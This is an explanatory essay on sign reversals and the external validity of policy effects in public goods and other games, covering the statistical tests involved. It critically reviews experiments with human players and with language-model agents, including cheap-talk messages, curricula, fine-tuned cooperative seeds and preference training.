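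Once the designs match, rejecting the hypothesis that all effects have the same sign is evidence against sign-congruent external validity. Slough and Tyson test for a difference in sign with two Bonferroni-corrected p-values, one against the hypothesis that every effect is negative and one against the hypothesis that every effect is positive. The larger of the two is the p-value for the test. For the six games, these are the same .0002 and .001 as in the partial conjunction tests for at least one benefit and at least one harm, so the p-value is about .001. That is smaller than the .0034 from the Gail and Simon test because the Bonferroni correction uses only the most extreme game, which works well when nearly all the evidence of harm comes from one game.

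### Common misreadings

Fines have a significant effect in game C and a non-significant one in game D, but the two effects differ by only 0.07. The standard error of that difference is √(0.05² + 0.05²), or 0.071, which gives a z-score of 1.0 and a p-value of .32. The results therefore don't show that fines work in C but not in D, and there may be no difference between the games to explain.

Comparing two games by whether each result is significant often produces false differences. If the true effect is the same in both games, and each study has an 80% chance of detecting it, exactly one of the two results will be significant 32% of the time. The remedy is to give an interval for each effect and test the difference between the effects directly, as *Statistical aspects of prognostic factor studies in oncology* advises for subgroups of patients.

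The same check applies to Rehm's fishery, where law-making raised intact survival by 22.5 percentage points in the rich lake and did not change it in the middle one. The difference between the two effects, also 22.5 points, has a standard error of roughly 11.5 and a p-value of about .05. So the evidence that the effect differs between the lakes is slightly weaker than the evidence of a benefit in the rich lake, which had an uncorrected p-value of .035.

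Treating a null result as a reversal is a worse mistake. The estimate for game E is negative, but its interval runs from −0.14 to 0.06 and includes the average benefit of 0.05. A researcher who counted negative estimates would report that fines fail in two of the six games, although only F provides good evidence of harm. The data don't show that fines are harmless in E either. To show that an effect is too small to matter, the whole interval has to lie within limits set in advance. If the limits are ±0.05 and the estimate is exactly zero, this takes about 77 pairs of runs in that game rather than 20.

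A spread estimated from two or three games can be badly misleading. If the researcher had stopped after games A, B and C, the estimates would have been +0.20, +0.15 and +0.12. These vary less than expected from noise alone, so the estimated spread and I² would both be zero. The average would be 0.16, with a z-score of 5.4, and the researcher could easily conclude that fines help about equally everywhere.

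When the true spread is 0.13 and each standard error is 0.05, the estimated spread comes out as zero by chance 28% of the time with two games, 12% with three, and about 1% with six. Even with six games, the estimate is imprecise. A 95% interval for the spread in the invented data runs from about 0.07 to 0.34.

The prediction interval gives some protection because its multiplier grows quickly as the number of games falls. With only games A, B and C, there is one degree of freedom and the multiplier is 12.7, so the interval runs from −0.21 to 0.52 even though the estimated spread is zero. With two games, there are no degrees of freedom, so the formula gives no interval. A researcher with two or three games can report each effect and test whether the signs differ, but needs an assumed spread, perhaps borrowed from similar policies, to make any numerical prediction about the next game.

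## What opposite signs do to a general claim

In the invented data, fines raise normalised efficiency by 0.20 in game A and lower it by 0.18 in game F, and the tests indicate that the difference in sign is real. The unconditional claim that fines raise efficiency is therefore false. The results still hold within each game, so anyone running game A should use fines and anyone running game F shouldn't. Claims about other outcomes, such as contributions, may still be true.

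### When the average changes sign

After such a result, a researcher might fall back on the claim that fines help on average. Suppose a share w of the games that someone will face resemble A and the rest resemble F. The average effect is then

0.20w − 0.18(1 − w),

which is positive only if w is above 0.18/0.38, or about 47%. A company whose games are 70% like A would gain 0.086 on average by using fines everywhere, while a company whose games are 30% like A would lose 0.066. Both figures follow from the same two experimental results.

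The break-even share is also uncertain. With a standard error of 0.05 in each game, its 95% interval runs from about 27% to 67%, so a company with an even mix can't tell whether using fines everywhere would help. More runs of A and F would narrow the interval, but the company would still need to know how often each kind of game comes up in its own work.

The average over all six invented games, 0.05, also gives each game the same weight. If games like F came up three times as often as each of the others, the weighted average would be just below zero.

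Knowing in advance which kind of game one is in helps much more. With an even mix of the two kinds, fines gain 0.01 on average if used everywhere and 0.10 if used only in games like A. This is the practical reason to look for a moderator rather than a more precise average.

### Punishment in 360 versions of a public goods game

Alsobay and colleagues looked for moderators on a large scale in an experiment with people. *Science* published the study in April 2026, according to MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026). The detailed figures are in the 2025 preprint.

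In each round, every player received 20 coins and chose how many to put into a common fund. The players then saw what each of them had contributed. In half of the experimental conditions, they could then punish one another by paying to take away each other's coins. The researchers varied 14 parameters, including whether punishment was allowed.

| Kind of feature | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Structure | Group size (2–20); number of rounds (1–30); whether players contribute any amount or all-or-nothing; whether coins start in the player's account ("opt-in") or in the fund ("opt-out") |
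| Information | Chat; whether players see one another's earnings; whether they see who punished or rewarded whom; whether they know how many rounds there are |
| Incentives | Return per coin contributed; whether players can punish; whether they can reward; the cost of doing either; the impact of a punishment; the impact of a reward |

The first wave had 320 conditions, spread evenly over the possible combinations, with one game each. The second wave had 40 conditions in 20 new, randomly drawn pairs, with 8 to 12 usable games per condition. In all, 7,100 people made 147,618 decisions. The researchers chose the return so that contributing never reduced the group's total earnings.

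| | Contributions without punishment | Contributions with punishment | Normalised efficiency without punishment | Normalised efficiency with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First wave | 73% | 80% | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Second wave | 74% | 82% | 0.72 | 0.68 |

Punishment made people contribute more but left groups poorer on average. The loss is clear in the first wave (p = .005) and borderline in the second (p = .056). It is also an average over an artificial mix of groups, about half of which could chat, so it might be quite different where people nearly always talk to one another.

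In the first wave, the effect on efficiency ranged from a 43% gain (0.56 to 0.80) to a 44% loss (0.78 to 0.44). In the second wave, it ranged from a 29% gain (0.63 to 0.81) to a 44% loss (0.72 to 0.40). These percentages are relative changes. The second-wave extremes are absolute changes of +0.18 and −0.32 on the scale used for the invented games.

The first-wave extremes are less certain than they look. Each pair has only one game on each side, which is too few to calculate a standard error. Alsobay and colleagues therefore used k-means clustering to sort the first-wave games into 20 groups with similar parameters, and estimated one effect per group. The 44% loss comes from a cluster of six settings, with six games on one side and seven on the other. Its effect is −0.34 with a standard error of 0.22, only 1.5 standard errors below zero. The 43% gain is much better supported, with an effect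 of 0.25 and a standard error of 0.07. Alsobay and colleagues describe the clusters mainly as a way to draw a graph, and treat the second wave as more reliable evidence.

Their tests of whether the effects differ gave mixed but fairly consistent results. The p-value for Q is .066 in the first wave, .048 in the second and .019 for both combined. A randomisation test of whether a single constant effect could account for the outcomes gave p-values below .01 in each wave. I² is 34% in the first wave and 37% in the second, so roughly two thirds of the variation between the estimates is probably noise.

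With that much noise, the most extreme of 20 estimates will usually overstate the true effects. If the second-wave estimates were all equally precise, the best guesses for the two extremes would be about +0.04 and −0.15, rather than +0.18 and −0.32. This calculation is rough because some pairs are noisier than others, but it suggests that the typical swings are much smaller than the headline percentages.

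The Gail and Simon formula, applied to the 20 first-wave clusters, gives a p-value of about .20, which is no evidence that the effect changes sign. But the formula has little power when nearly all the evidence for a gain comes from one cluster, as it does here. That cluster's own p-value is about .006 after correction for 20 attempts. No single cluster gives much evidence of harm, but the overall average gives strong evidence, because the average effect can't be negative unless punishment does harm in at least some games. Together, the two findings support a reversal, although this combination of tests was chosen after the results were known.

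### Predicting the effect in a new game

No one can predict a policy's effect in the next game just from a list of effects with opposite signs. Alsobay and colleagues therefore used statistical models to predict efficiency with punishment from a game's parameters and the group's efficiency without punishment. They fitted the models to 150 matched pairs from the first wave and tested them on the 20 pairs from the second. Someone who has watched a game run without a policy and must decide whether to introduce it faces a similar task.

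The best model was an *elastic net*, a linear regression that shrinks weak coefficients towards zero. The model also included the product of every pair of features, so the effect of a longer game, for example, could differ between groups with and without chat. For comparison, 53 academics and 500 laypeople made the same predictions, and the researchers averaged the forecasts within each group.

The outcome was raw rather than normalised efficiency. The typical error in the table is the root mean squared error. R² measures how much smaller a method's squared errors are than those from always predicting the first wave's mean efficiency with punishment, so a method that only matches this baseline has an R² of 0.

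| Prediction | Typical error (percentage points) | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Elastic net | 4.52 | 0.53 |
| Ordinary regression | 5.22 | 0.38 |
| Laypeople, pooled | 6.44 | 0.05 |
| Experts, pooled | 6.53 | 0.02 |
| The first-wave mean for every game | 6.61 | 0 |
| The first-wave average effect in every game | 6.79 | −0.06 |
| No effect in any game | 7.13 | −0.16 |

The last two rows directly test size transfer. Assuming that punishment would have its average effect in each new game gave only slightly better predictions than assuming it would have no effect. The elastic net's squared errors were about 56% smaller than those from assuming the average effect, so the games' features predicted much of the variation that had looked unpredictable.

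R² doesn't measure how often a prediction has the right sign. If the errors are roughly normal and unbiased, with a typical size of 4.5 points, a predicted gain of 2 points has about a 67% chance of being a gain, and a predicted gain of 10 points has a nearly 99% chance. A decision-maker could reasonably act on the larger forecast but test the smaller one first.

Twenty pairs are a small test set. The 95% interval for the elastic net's error is 3.35 to 5.69 points. The interval for its advantage over the pooled experts is −0.10 to 3.71, which just includes zero, and for its advantage over the pooled laypeople it is 0.03 to 3.86. No individual forecaster beat the model, though the best layperson came extremely close. The researchers registered the models' predictions after collecting the second-wave outcomes but before collecting the human forecasts. They acknowledge that fixing the whole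 fitting procedure before running the games would have been stricter.

### Which features mattered

To find out which features the model relied on, Alsobay and colleagues shuffled the values of one feature at a time across the 20 test pairs and measured how much worse the predictions became.

| Feature shuffled | Increase in error | How it relates to efficiency with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 60% | Higher with chat |
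| Opt-out framing | 18% | Higher if players can contribute any amount, lower if they must contribute all or nothing |
| Number of rounds | 11.5% | Longer games help only with chat, and help less if players see one another's earnings |
| Rewards available | 4.6% | Higher with rewards |

The cost and strength of punishment hardly mattered. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that players who can talk may agree on what everyone should contribute and whom to punish, so they waste less on arbitrary or vengeful fines. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

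There is another reason to be cautious about how large a role chat plays. In the first wave, the model's input for "efficiency without punishment" came from a single game, so it was a noisy measure of how well such groups normally do. A feature that raises efficiency with or without punishment would then improve the predictions even if it didn't change the effect of punishment. Showing that chat moderates the effect of punishment requires comparing that effect in games with and without chat.

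Alsobay and colleagues preregistered the second wave's conditions and sample sizes, as well as the contest between models and forecasters. They describe everything else, including the ranking of features, as exploratory. "Longer games help only with chat" is therefore a good hypothesis for the next experiment rather than an established result.

All 360 conditions belong to one family of games, which leaves out features that could matter a great deal. For instance, players always saw exactly what the others had contributed. Ambrus and Greiner (2011) studied long public goods games in which players sometimes received imperfect information about one another's contributions. With perfect information, harsher punishment raised average earnings, net of the costs of punishing. With imperfect information, a standard punishment lowered them, and only a very severe one brought them back to about what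 they were without punishment. A model fitted only to games with perfect information can't learn how imperfect information changes the effect of punishment.

The players were also online participants, mostly from the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, and *Trust, Punishment, and Cooperation Across 18 Societies* cites evidence that the effectiveness of punishment varies between societies. Artificial agents may differ even more. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports a comparison in which punishment raised people's final-round contributions by about twelve tokens but slightly lowered those of language-model agents. MIT Sloan quotes Almaatouq, one of the experiment's designers, as saying that such games differ greatly from real settings and that a policymaker should run this kind of experiment in the setting of interest. A developer of software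 agents could follow the same advice by reusing the method, but shouldn't reuse the fitted model.

### Repairing the claim

If statistical tests support a reversal and the studies used the same policy, baseline and outcome, the researcher can try to replace the refuted claim with a conditional one.

1. Propose a moderator. It should be a feature that anyone can observe before using the policy, and there should be a reason why it would change the policy's effect.
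2. Predict the sign of the effect in games that nobody has run yet, and write the predictions down. Some of these games should be ones where a rival explanation predicts the opposite sign.
3. Run those games with enough runs to tell a benefit from a harm in each.
4. Restate the claim with its condition and its range of games. If the predictions fail, drop the moderator and keep only the separate results.

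Research on punishment has gone through parts of this cycle. Discover's *Why punishment is worth it in the end* describes an experiment by Gächter and colleagues in which groups of three played for ten or fifty rounds. Groups that could punish ended up better off in the longer game, so length was a plausible moderator. *In the long-run we are all dead* (Engelmann and Nikiforakis, 2012) summarises earlier evidence as showing that the benefits of punishment can outweigh its costs if the game is long enough and players can't take revenge for being punished. The results from Alsobay and colleagues suggest that length helps only when players can chat. But their games had at most 30 rounds, so they don't rule out that a fifty-round game would help even without chat.

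A moderator is most convincing when it correctly predicts a reversal. For example, fines should lower earnings where contributing destroys value. Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017) tested a version of this with people in *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*. Each unit contributed returned 0.2 units to each of the group's four players, so the group lost 0.2 units on every unit contributed. Average contributions were 0.7 units a round without punishment and 3.4 with it (p = .007). Over the experiment, players who could punish earned an average of 10.8 units less than those who could not.

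The extra contributions account for all of that loss, because players contributed 2.7 more units a round for 20 rounds, and 0.2 was destroyed per extra unit, for a total of 10.8. The figure therefore seems to leave out what players spent on punishing, and including it would make the loss larger.

People could have used punishment to stop the waste, but they mostly punished those who contributed little. When Abbink and colleagues asked new participants how others would judge each contribution, more than half rated contributing nothing as very inappropriate, even though it was best for the group. So the claim that punishment raises earnings must at least be limited to games where contributing benefits the group. The result also supports a more specific claim, that punishment enforces whatever the players consider proper, which could be used to predict results in quite different kinds of games.

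### Moderators invented afterwards

A researcher can easily find a feature that seems to explain a reversal. In the six invented games, fines clearly help in A, B and C and clearly harm in F. A feature that has nothing to do with fines, and is present in each game with probability one half, has a 1 in 8 chance of separating F from the other three perfectly. A researcher who looks through 14 such features has an 85% chance of finding at least one that does. If the feature has to match the signs of all six estimates, the chance is still 36%.

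A moderator found this way may be right, but the games that suggested it can't also be used to test it. The same is true of the explanation for the reversal between Gathering and Wolfpack. New games are a fair test only if the prediction could fail there. If a policy helps in most games, always predicting a benefit will be right most of the time, so predictions based on the moderator have to be more accurate than that.

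Some conditions make a claim impossible to test. "Fines help in groups that use them wisely" can't be false if the only sign of wise use is that the group did well. Adding many conditions also leaves little to test. If each one excludes half of the remaining games, a claim with six conditions covers less than 2% of the original range. A new condition is worth adding when it correctly predicts results in games other than the one that prompted it. If it only excludes that game, the researcher would do better to report the game as an exception.

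### One claim from start to finish

This example of a restatement uses the same invented data and adds further invented results. The original claim was that fines raise normalised efficiency in public goods games played by a particular language model.

Games A, B and C have a chat channel and last ten rounds. Game F has no chat and lasts three rounds, so either chat or length could explain the reversal. Game D has chat but only three rounds, while game E has ten rounds but no chat. The estimates are +0.05 for D and −0.04 for E, which weakly suggests that chat is the explanation, but the difference has a p-value of about .20.

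The researcher proposes chat as the moderator, reasoning that agents who can talk will agree on a contribution and fine only those who break the agreement. If so, fines should help in every game with chat and hurt in every game without it. If game length matters instead, fines should help in ten-round games and hurt in three-round games. The researcher writes down both sets of predictions, then builds four new games with group sizes and returns that the first six didn't use. Each new game gets 80 matched pairs of runs, which gives a standard error of 0.025.

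| | Ten rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | +0.14 | +0.08 |
| No chat | −0.09 | −0.07 |

All four signs match the prediction based on chat, and each estimate is at least 2.8 standard errors from zero. The prediction based on length fails in two of the four games. On average, chat changes the effect of fines by 0.19, with a standard error of 0.025. Going from three rounds to ten changes the effect by 0.02, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.07, so length could still matter a little.

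Two games with chat are too few to support a claim about all public goods games with chat. The researcher defines a range of games with 3 to 12 agents and 3 to 10 rounds, in which the group always gains from contributions. She draws eight games with chat and eight without at random from this range, and runs 20 pairs in each game. Suppose the average effect is +0.10 with chat and −0.08 without, and the between-game spread is 0.05 in each set.

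For a new game with chat, the prediction interval then runs from about −0.04 to 0.24, and fines have about a 96% chance of helping. For a new game without chat, the interval runs from −0.22 to 0.06, and fines have about a 92% chance of doing harm. Before the researcher knew about chat, the chance that fines would help in a new game was about 63%.

The restated claim could be: "In public goods games with 3 to 12 copies of this model, 3 to 10 rounds and a group gain from contributing, fines raise normalised efficiency by about 0.10 on average when the agents can chat, and lower it by about 0.08 when they can't. Small exceptions are likely." This is much more useful than "fines raise efficiency" to someone deciding whether to use fines, and readers can tell which games could refute it. It doesn't cover groups of fifty, because group size may change the effect outside the tested range.

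A company whose agents can't chat also can't conclude from these results that it should add a chat channel and then fines. That would change two things at once, and the experiments measured only the effect of fines with the channel held fixed. Chat might raise efficiency without any fines, or it might let agents collude in ways the company doesn't want. The company would have to compare its present system with one that adds only chat and one that adds both chat and fines.

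## What transfer tests with language-model agents have found

In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested several policies on language models in more than one game. These policies included message channels, advice drawn from earlier games, extra training and requests to reason step by step. Most of the tests support narrower claims than their headline figures suggest, because they cover few games, have few independent runs, or measure an outcome that means different things in different games.

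### One-word messages

In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) let each of four agents send the others one word before they all chose an action. Economists call this *cheap talk* because sending a message doesn't lower the sender's payoff or commit the sender to an action.

The first game was a Stag Hunt with four players and three rounds. If all four hunt stag, each gets 10 points. If anyone hunts hare, the hare hunters get 3 points each and the stag hunters get nothing. Hunting stag therefore has a higher expected score than hunting hare only if the chance that all three others hunt stag is above 30%. If they choose independently, each has to be at least 67% likely to hunt stag.

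| Group | Stag choices without messages | Stag choices with messages |
|---|---|---|
| Four different models | 0% | 48.3% |
| Two pairs of related models | 52.2% | 50.0% |

In the groups made of pairs, average earnings rose from 17.9 points to 30.0, which doesn't fit the second row. Players can average 30 points over three rounds only if everyone hunts stag every time, which would be a cooperation rate of 100%. Perhaps the calculation counted each message as an uncooperative action. The highest possible rate would then be 50%, and the reported 48.3% among four different models would correspond to a true rate of about 97%. Messages seem to have helped the mixed groups on either reading, but 48.3% is a poor estimate of how much.

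The second game was a public goods game with punishment. Each of four players received 20 tokens a round and could pay 1 token to take 3 from another player. Madmoun and Lahlou ran the game with two multipliers.

| Multiplier | Contributions without messages | Contributions with messages | Earnings without messages | Earnings with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 48% | 71% | 184.4 | 127.5 |
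| 4.0 | 55% | 100% | 457.9 | 480.0 |

Messages raised contributions at both multipliers, but earnings apparently fell at 1.6 and rose at 4.0. Theory gives some reason to expect a difference. In this Stag Hunt, a hare hunter gets 3 points whatever the others do, so it gains nothing by tricking them into hunting stag. At a multiplier of 1.6, a free-rider gains from the other players' contributions, so it has a motive to promise cooperation and then hold back. At a multiplier of 4.0 with four players, each token contributed returns exactly one token to the contributor, so a player loses nothing by contributing and the game is no longer a social dilemma.

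The reported fall in earnings may still be an error. Madmoun and Lahlou describe a ten-round game, in which full contribution at a multiplier of 4.0 would earn each player 800 tokens. They report that players in groups with messages earned 480 and call this optimal, but 480 is what full contribution would earn in six rounds. The groups without messages must have played more than six rounds, because contributing 55% of their tokens for six rounds would have earned each player at most 318, less than the paper reports. If the groups with messages played six rounds and the others played ten, messages raised earnings per round from 45.8 to 80 tokens at a multiplier of 4.0 and from 18.4 to 21.3 at the other multiplier.

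Heavy punishment over ten rounds could also produce these totals, but it would have to reduce earnings by exactly 320 tokens per player at the higher multiplier, and by the same amount in a repeat with three OpenAI models, where the total was also 480.0. Madmoun and Lahlou don't report the number of runs for any of the communication tests. The evidence suggests that messages affect cooperation in the same direction in both kinds of game, but their effect on earnings at the lower multiplier remains unresolved.

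### Lessons from earlier games

Madmoun and Lahlou's other policy was a *curriculum*, a series of simpler games played before the target game. The agents played a three-round Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs, then a four-player version, then a short public goods game. After each game, a separate model, Claude Opus 4.1, used the results to write two or three sentences of strategic advice, which went into the agents' instructions for the next game. The target game, played last, was the public goods game with punishment and a multiplier of 1.6.

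| Preparation | Average earnings | Standard deviation | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 211.7 | 22.7 | 30 |
| Short public goods game only | 199.0 | 52.8 | 30 |
| All the games in random order | 182.0 | 39.8 | 30 |
| Full curriculum | 153.6 | 40.1 | 29 |

The full curriculum lowered earnings by 58.1 tokens (27.4%), with a standard error of about 8.5, which is strong evidence of harm in this game. The shortest preparation lowered earnings by 12.7 tokens, with a standard error of about 10.5, so it may have had no effect.

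Agents have little time to reward or punish each other in a three-round Prisoner's Dilemma, so the advice from that game included a suggestion to "defect from round 1 to avoid being the sole cooperator". Agents then cited such advice in the ten-round game, where cooperation had a better chance. Madmoun and Lahlou call this "learned pessimism" and found it in 62% of the reasoning they coded from the full curriculum.

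Pessimism about contributing can't be the whole explanation. If nobody contributes or punishes, each player keeps 200 tokens over ten rounds. The groups with the full curriculum earned 153.6, and contributions can only raise a group's earnings, so punishment must have reduced earnings by at least 46 tokens per player. Agents that had learned only to expect defection would have kept their tokens and earned more.

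A further test separated the effect of the advice from that of the games. Agents went through the same games but received bland lessons such as "Consider your options carefully". They earned 251.1 tokens on average, compared with 211.7 for agents with no preparation. The models' weights never changed, so if only the lessons carried over from one game to the next, a few bland sentences in the instructions raised earnings by 39 tokens. The strategic advice lowered earnings by 39% relative to the bland lessons, compared with 27% relative to no preparation.

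The baseline also seems to vary between experiments. Groups without preparation earned 211.7 tokens in the curriculum experiment, while groups without messages earned 184.4 in what appears to be the same game.

Madmoun and Lahlou showed that advice from three short dilemmas harmed four models in one longer game. They didn't measure whether the advice helped in the short games that produced it, so the result isn't a sign reversal in the sense used so far. They acknowledge that a curriculum that started with a Stag Hunt, or one that a person wrote, could have the opposite effect.

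### From the Red-Black Game to Sugarscape

Training changes a model's weights, so its effects might be more general than those of a few sentences of advice. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a model on one game and tested it in a very different one.

The source game was the Red-Black Game, a Prisoner's Dilemma between two teams of five. In each of ten rounds, the members of each team discuss whether to choose red or black and then vote. Both teams gain 3 points if both choose black and lose 3 if both choose red. If they choose differently, the team that chose red gains 6 and the other loses 6. Three of the rounds count three, five and ten times as much.

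Hsing and colleagues had a large model, Kimi-K2, write arguments for cooperation in five versions of the game, with stories about subjects such as climate policy and vaccines. They kept the arguments based on collective welfare, discarded those favoring retaliation, and fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, on the ones they kept. They then placed one fine-tuned agent, called a *seed*, in a team with four copies of Qwen3-14B that had not been fine-tuned.

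In three versions that the training had not used, one seed raised the team's cooperation rate from 24.8% to 62.2%, and five seeds raised it to 95.6%. As a control, Hsing and colleagues trained the same model on general reasoning examples, and five of those agents cooperated only 31% of the time, so the content of the training mattered. With ten runs for each version and team, this is fairly good evidence that the effect carries over to new stories about the same game.

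Even there, the size of the effect varied a great deal. In a smaller test with five runs per setting, one seed raised cooperation from 32% to 36% in a story about trade wars and from 38% to 80% in a story about sharing computer chips, although the payoffs were the same in both.

Cooperating more also lowered a team's own score. According to the appendix, the opponent in the main experiments always chose red. Against it, a team loses 150 points by always choosing black and 75 by always choosing red. Choosing black still raises the two teams' combined total from −150 to 0, because the opponent gains more than the team loses. Anyone whose agents face such an opponent would want to know both figures before using the seeds.

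In the target game, Sugarscape, 100 agents on a 20 × 20 grid gather sugar and spice and die if they run out of either. Most need more of one than the other, so they have to trade. After two agents agree on a trade, each can deliver what it promised or keep it. Hsing and colleagues filled one simulation with trained agents and another with untrained ones, and told all of them to act as exploiters.

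| | Untrained agents | Trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters that ended in a completed trade | 21.6% | 91.5% |
| Agents that died of old age rather than hunger | 13% | 85% |
| Average lifespan | 44.3 steps | 72.4 steps |

The differences are large, and nothing in the training data concerned sugar, spice or bargaining in pairs. But Hsing and colleagues don't report how many times they ran each simulation. If they ran each once, they have two observations rather than 200, and the variation between runs is unknown. A gap of 70 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, but the exact figure of 91.5% is less reliable.

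This comparison also had no group with the general reasoning training. Trades in Sugarscape require an offer in a fixed format, and trained agents might complete more trades partly because fine-tuning made them better at producing valid offers or less likely to follow the exploiter instructions. Running the control model in Sugarscape would help settle this.

The Sugarscape comparison also tested something different from the Red-Black Game. In the Red-Black Game, one trained agent could change the votes of four untrained ones. In this Sugarscape comparison, either every agent had the training or none did, so the result shows that trained agents traded well with one another. Hsing and colleagues tested the influence on untrained agents separately, by mixing trained agents with altruistic instructions into a neutral population. The table gives the share of successful trades between two untrained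 agents.

| Trained share of the population | Whole simulation | Steps 61–80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 34.8% | 17.9% |
| 20% | 34.5% | 9.7% |
| 40% | 30.2% | 30.0% |
| 50% | 38.2% | 55.3% |

Over the whole simulation, the trained agents made little difference to how untrained agents treated one another. The late improvement in the population with 50% trained agents is larger, but three quarters of the agents starved in the population without trained agents, so the late figures compare different kinds of survivors. The trained agents also had altruistic instructions, and untrained agents with those instructions might have had the same effect.

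Hsing and colleagues attribute the weaker influence to how agents talk. In the Red-Black Game, all teammates hear every argument, while agents in Sugarscape talk in pairs. Hsing and colleagues had already shown that the arguments matter, since a single seed that could state its vote but not argue for it left cooperation at 38%. Their explanation is plausible, but the two games differ in many other ways. Running the Red-Black Game with private conversations would test the explanation directly.

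A third game provides more evidence that seeds influence other agents. In a public goods game without voting, the untrained agents' contribution score was 58.5 with no seeds, 65.8 with one and 73.4 with four. The effect is in the same direction as in the Red-Black Game, but the effect of one seed looks much smaller. Across the three games, the tendency to cooperate seems to have carried over well, but the ability to make others cooperate only partly.

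### New models in the same game

Hsing and colleagues also placed their Qwen seed among two other models in the Red-Black Game, with five runs for each of three stories.

| Untrained teammates | No seed | One seed | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 24.8% | 62.2% | 50% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 65% | 92% | 77% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 41% | 66% | 41% |

The effect had the same sign in both new models. LLaMA teams had much less room to improve than Qwen teams. They gained fewer points but a larger share of the available gain, so which model looks more responsive depends on which measure is used.

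Hsing and colleagues also used the same method to train a seed to argue for defection, and one such agent cut cooperation in a LLaMA team from 62% to 13%. Developers who rely on seeds would therefore also have to worry about other people adding agents that reduce cooperation.

These tests support claims about more models in one game, but they don't show that the Sugarscape result carries over to other games.

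### Training a model to have a preference

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) tried training GPT-4o to pursue a stated goal, rather than to cooperate, and letting the right behaviour follow from each game's payoffs. If this works, transfer should be easier to predict, because the goal specifies what the agent ought to do in any game.

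They trained a rational agent to maximise its own expected payoff, and a moral agent to maximise

(1 − κ) × (own payoff, given what the other player is expected to do) + κ × (own payoff if the other player did the same as the agent),

with κ set to 0.5. The second part represents the question of what would happen if everyone acted this way. Each agent learned from 400 worked examples of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player moves first and the other sees the move before answering.

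One example for the rational agent has T = 90, R = 81, P = 38 and S = 34. A second mover earns more by defecting, whatever the first mover did. The worked answer for the first move is based on the assumption that 28% of people return cooperation and 11% cooperate after a defection. A first mover then earns an average of 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.2 by cooperating and 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.7 by defecting. The correct answer is therefore to cooperate when moving first and defect when moving second.

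Lu and colleagues then tested the agents in the same type of game with different payoffs, and in two new games. In the Trust Game, one player can invest, and the other can share the proceeds or keep them all. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split 100 points, and if the other rejects the proposal, each gets 10. The researchers used six sets of payoffs per game and ran 50 sessions with each set. The table compares the second mover's choices with those of a player who only wants points.

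| Second mover's decision | Choice that earns most | GPT-4o before training | Rational agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma | Never | 98% | 0% |
| Share the proceeds in the Trust Game | Never | 95% | 55% |
| Accept an unequal split in the Ultimatum Game | Always | 92% | 56% |

Training moved the model all the way to the intended behaviour in the type of game it had practised and part of the way in the Trust Game, but moved it away from the intended behaviour in the Ultimatum Game. When accepting was worth 15 points and rejecting was worth 10, the agent meant to be rational rejected every time, while untrained GPT-4o accepted in 54% of sessions.

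Even in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent may have learned a fixed answer instead of how to calculate one. For all six sets of payoffs, it answered as in the example above, cooperating first and defecting second. With payoffs of 90, 45, 15 and 10 and the agent's own stated beliefs about the other player, cooperating first is worth 27.5 points and defecting first about 50. Lu and colleagues suggest that the training set contained too many examples in which cooperating first was correct.

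The moral agent did better in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Trust Game, where it mostly cooperated, but less so when the payoff for cooperating was low. In the Ultimatum Game, Lu and colleagues expect a player with this kind of preference to propose an unequal split and accept any offer, but their agent always proposed an equal split and accepted only 49% of unequal offers.

The most distant game was a pricing contest between two firms over 300 rounds. If each firm maximises its own profit in a single round, both charge 1.47, while a monopolist owning both would charge 1.93. Lu and colleagues ran each pair of identical agents three times with instructions stressing long-run profit and three times with instructions encouraging undercutting. The first column below shows the result of applying each agent's formula to a single round against a copy of itself.

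| Agent | Price from the formula | Long-run profit instructions | Undercutting instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained GPT-4o | – | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| Rational | 1.47 | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| Moral | 1.71 | 1.64 | 1.44 |

Both kinds of training lowered prices with both sets of instructions, which is good for customers. The moral agent charged less than the rational one in both conditions, and Lu and colleagues regard its low prices as consistent with its moral preference. However, their formula predicts that the moral agent will charge more than the rational one, because it includes the firm's profit but not the effect on customers. Both firms earn more when both prices go up, so a firm that considers what it would earn if its rival charged the same price has a reason to charge more than 1.47.

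A repeated game can support prices above the single-round level, so the formula's prices are only a rough guide. Each condition also had only three independent runs, although the averages pool 60 rounds. But if a lower price counts as moral here because it helps customers, and cooperation counts as moral in the Prisoner's Dilemma because it helps the other player, the agent isn't following one stated preference across both games.

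Lu and colleagues also asked the agents about self-driving cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more pedestrians, in 200 sessions per study. On a scale from 0 to 100, the rational agent's willingness to buy such a car averaged 87.5 when it imagined riding with a coworker and 20 when it imagined riding with a relative. The moral agent's averages were about 67 and 66. The rational formula has no term for relatives, so the difference between the rational agent's two averages must come from something other than the preference in the training data. This test is also a questionnaire with no other player, so it provides little evidence about multi-agent settings.

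The study is evidence that 400 examples from one game can change a model's choices in quite different games. It is much weaker evidence that a preference carried over, because the changes often don't match that preference. Each agent type also seems to come from a single training run, and another run on the same examples might generalise differently.

### Many layouts of one game

Hsing and colleagues trained on five stories about one game, and Lu and colleagues trained on 400 sets of payoffs for one game. In reinforcement learning, researchers can vary the training games much more widely. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) did this in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* with Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen and prepare and deliver soup together.

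Earlier methods usually trained an agent in one kitchen with many different partners, in the hope that it would learn to work with anyone. Jha and colleagues instead trained the agent with a copy of itself in many different kitchens. Their program can generate about 10¹⁷ solvable layouts. They trained each method for three billion steps and repeated the training with six random seeds.

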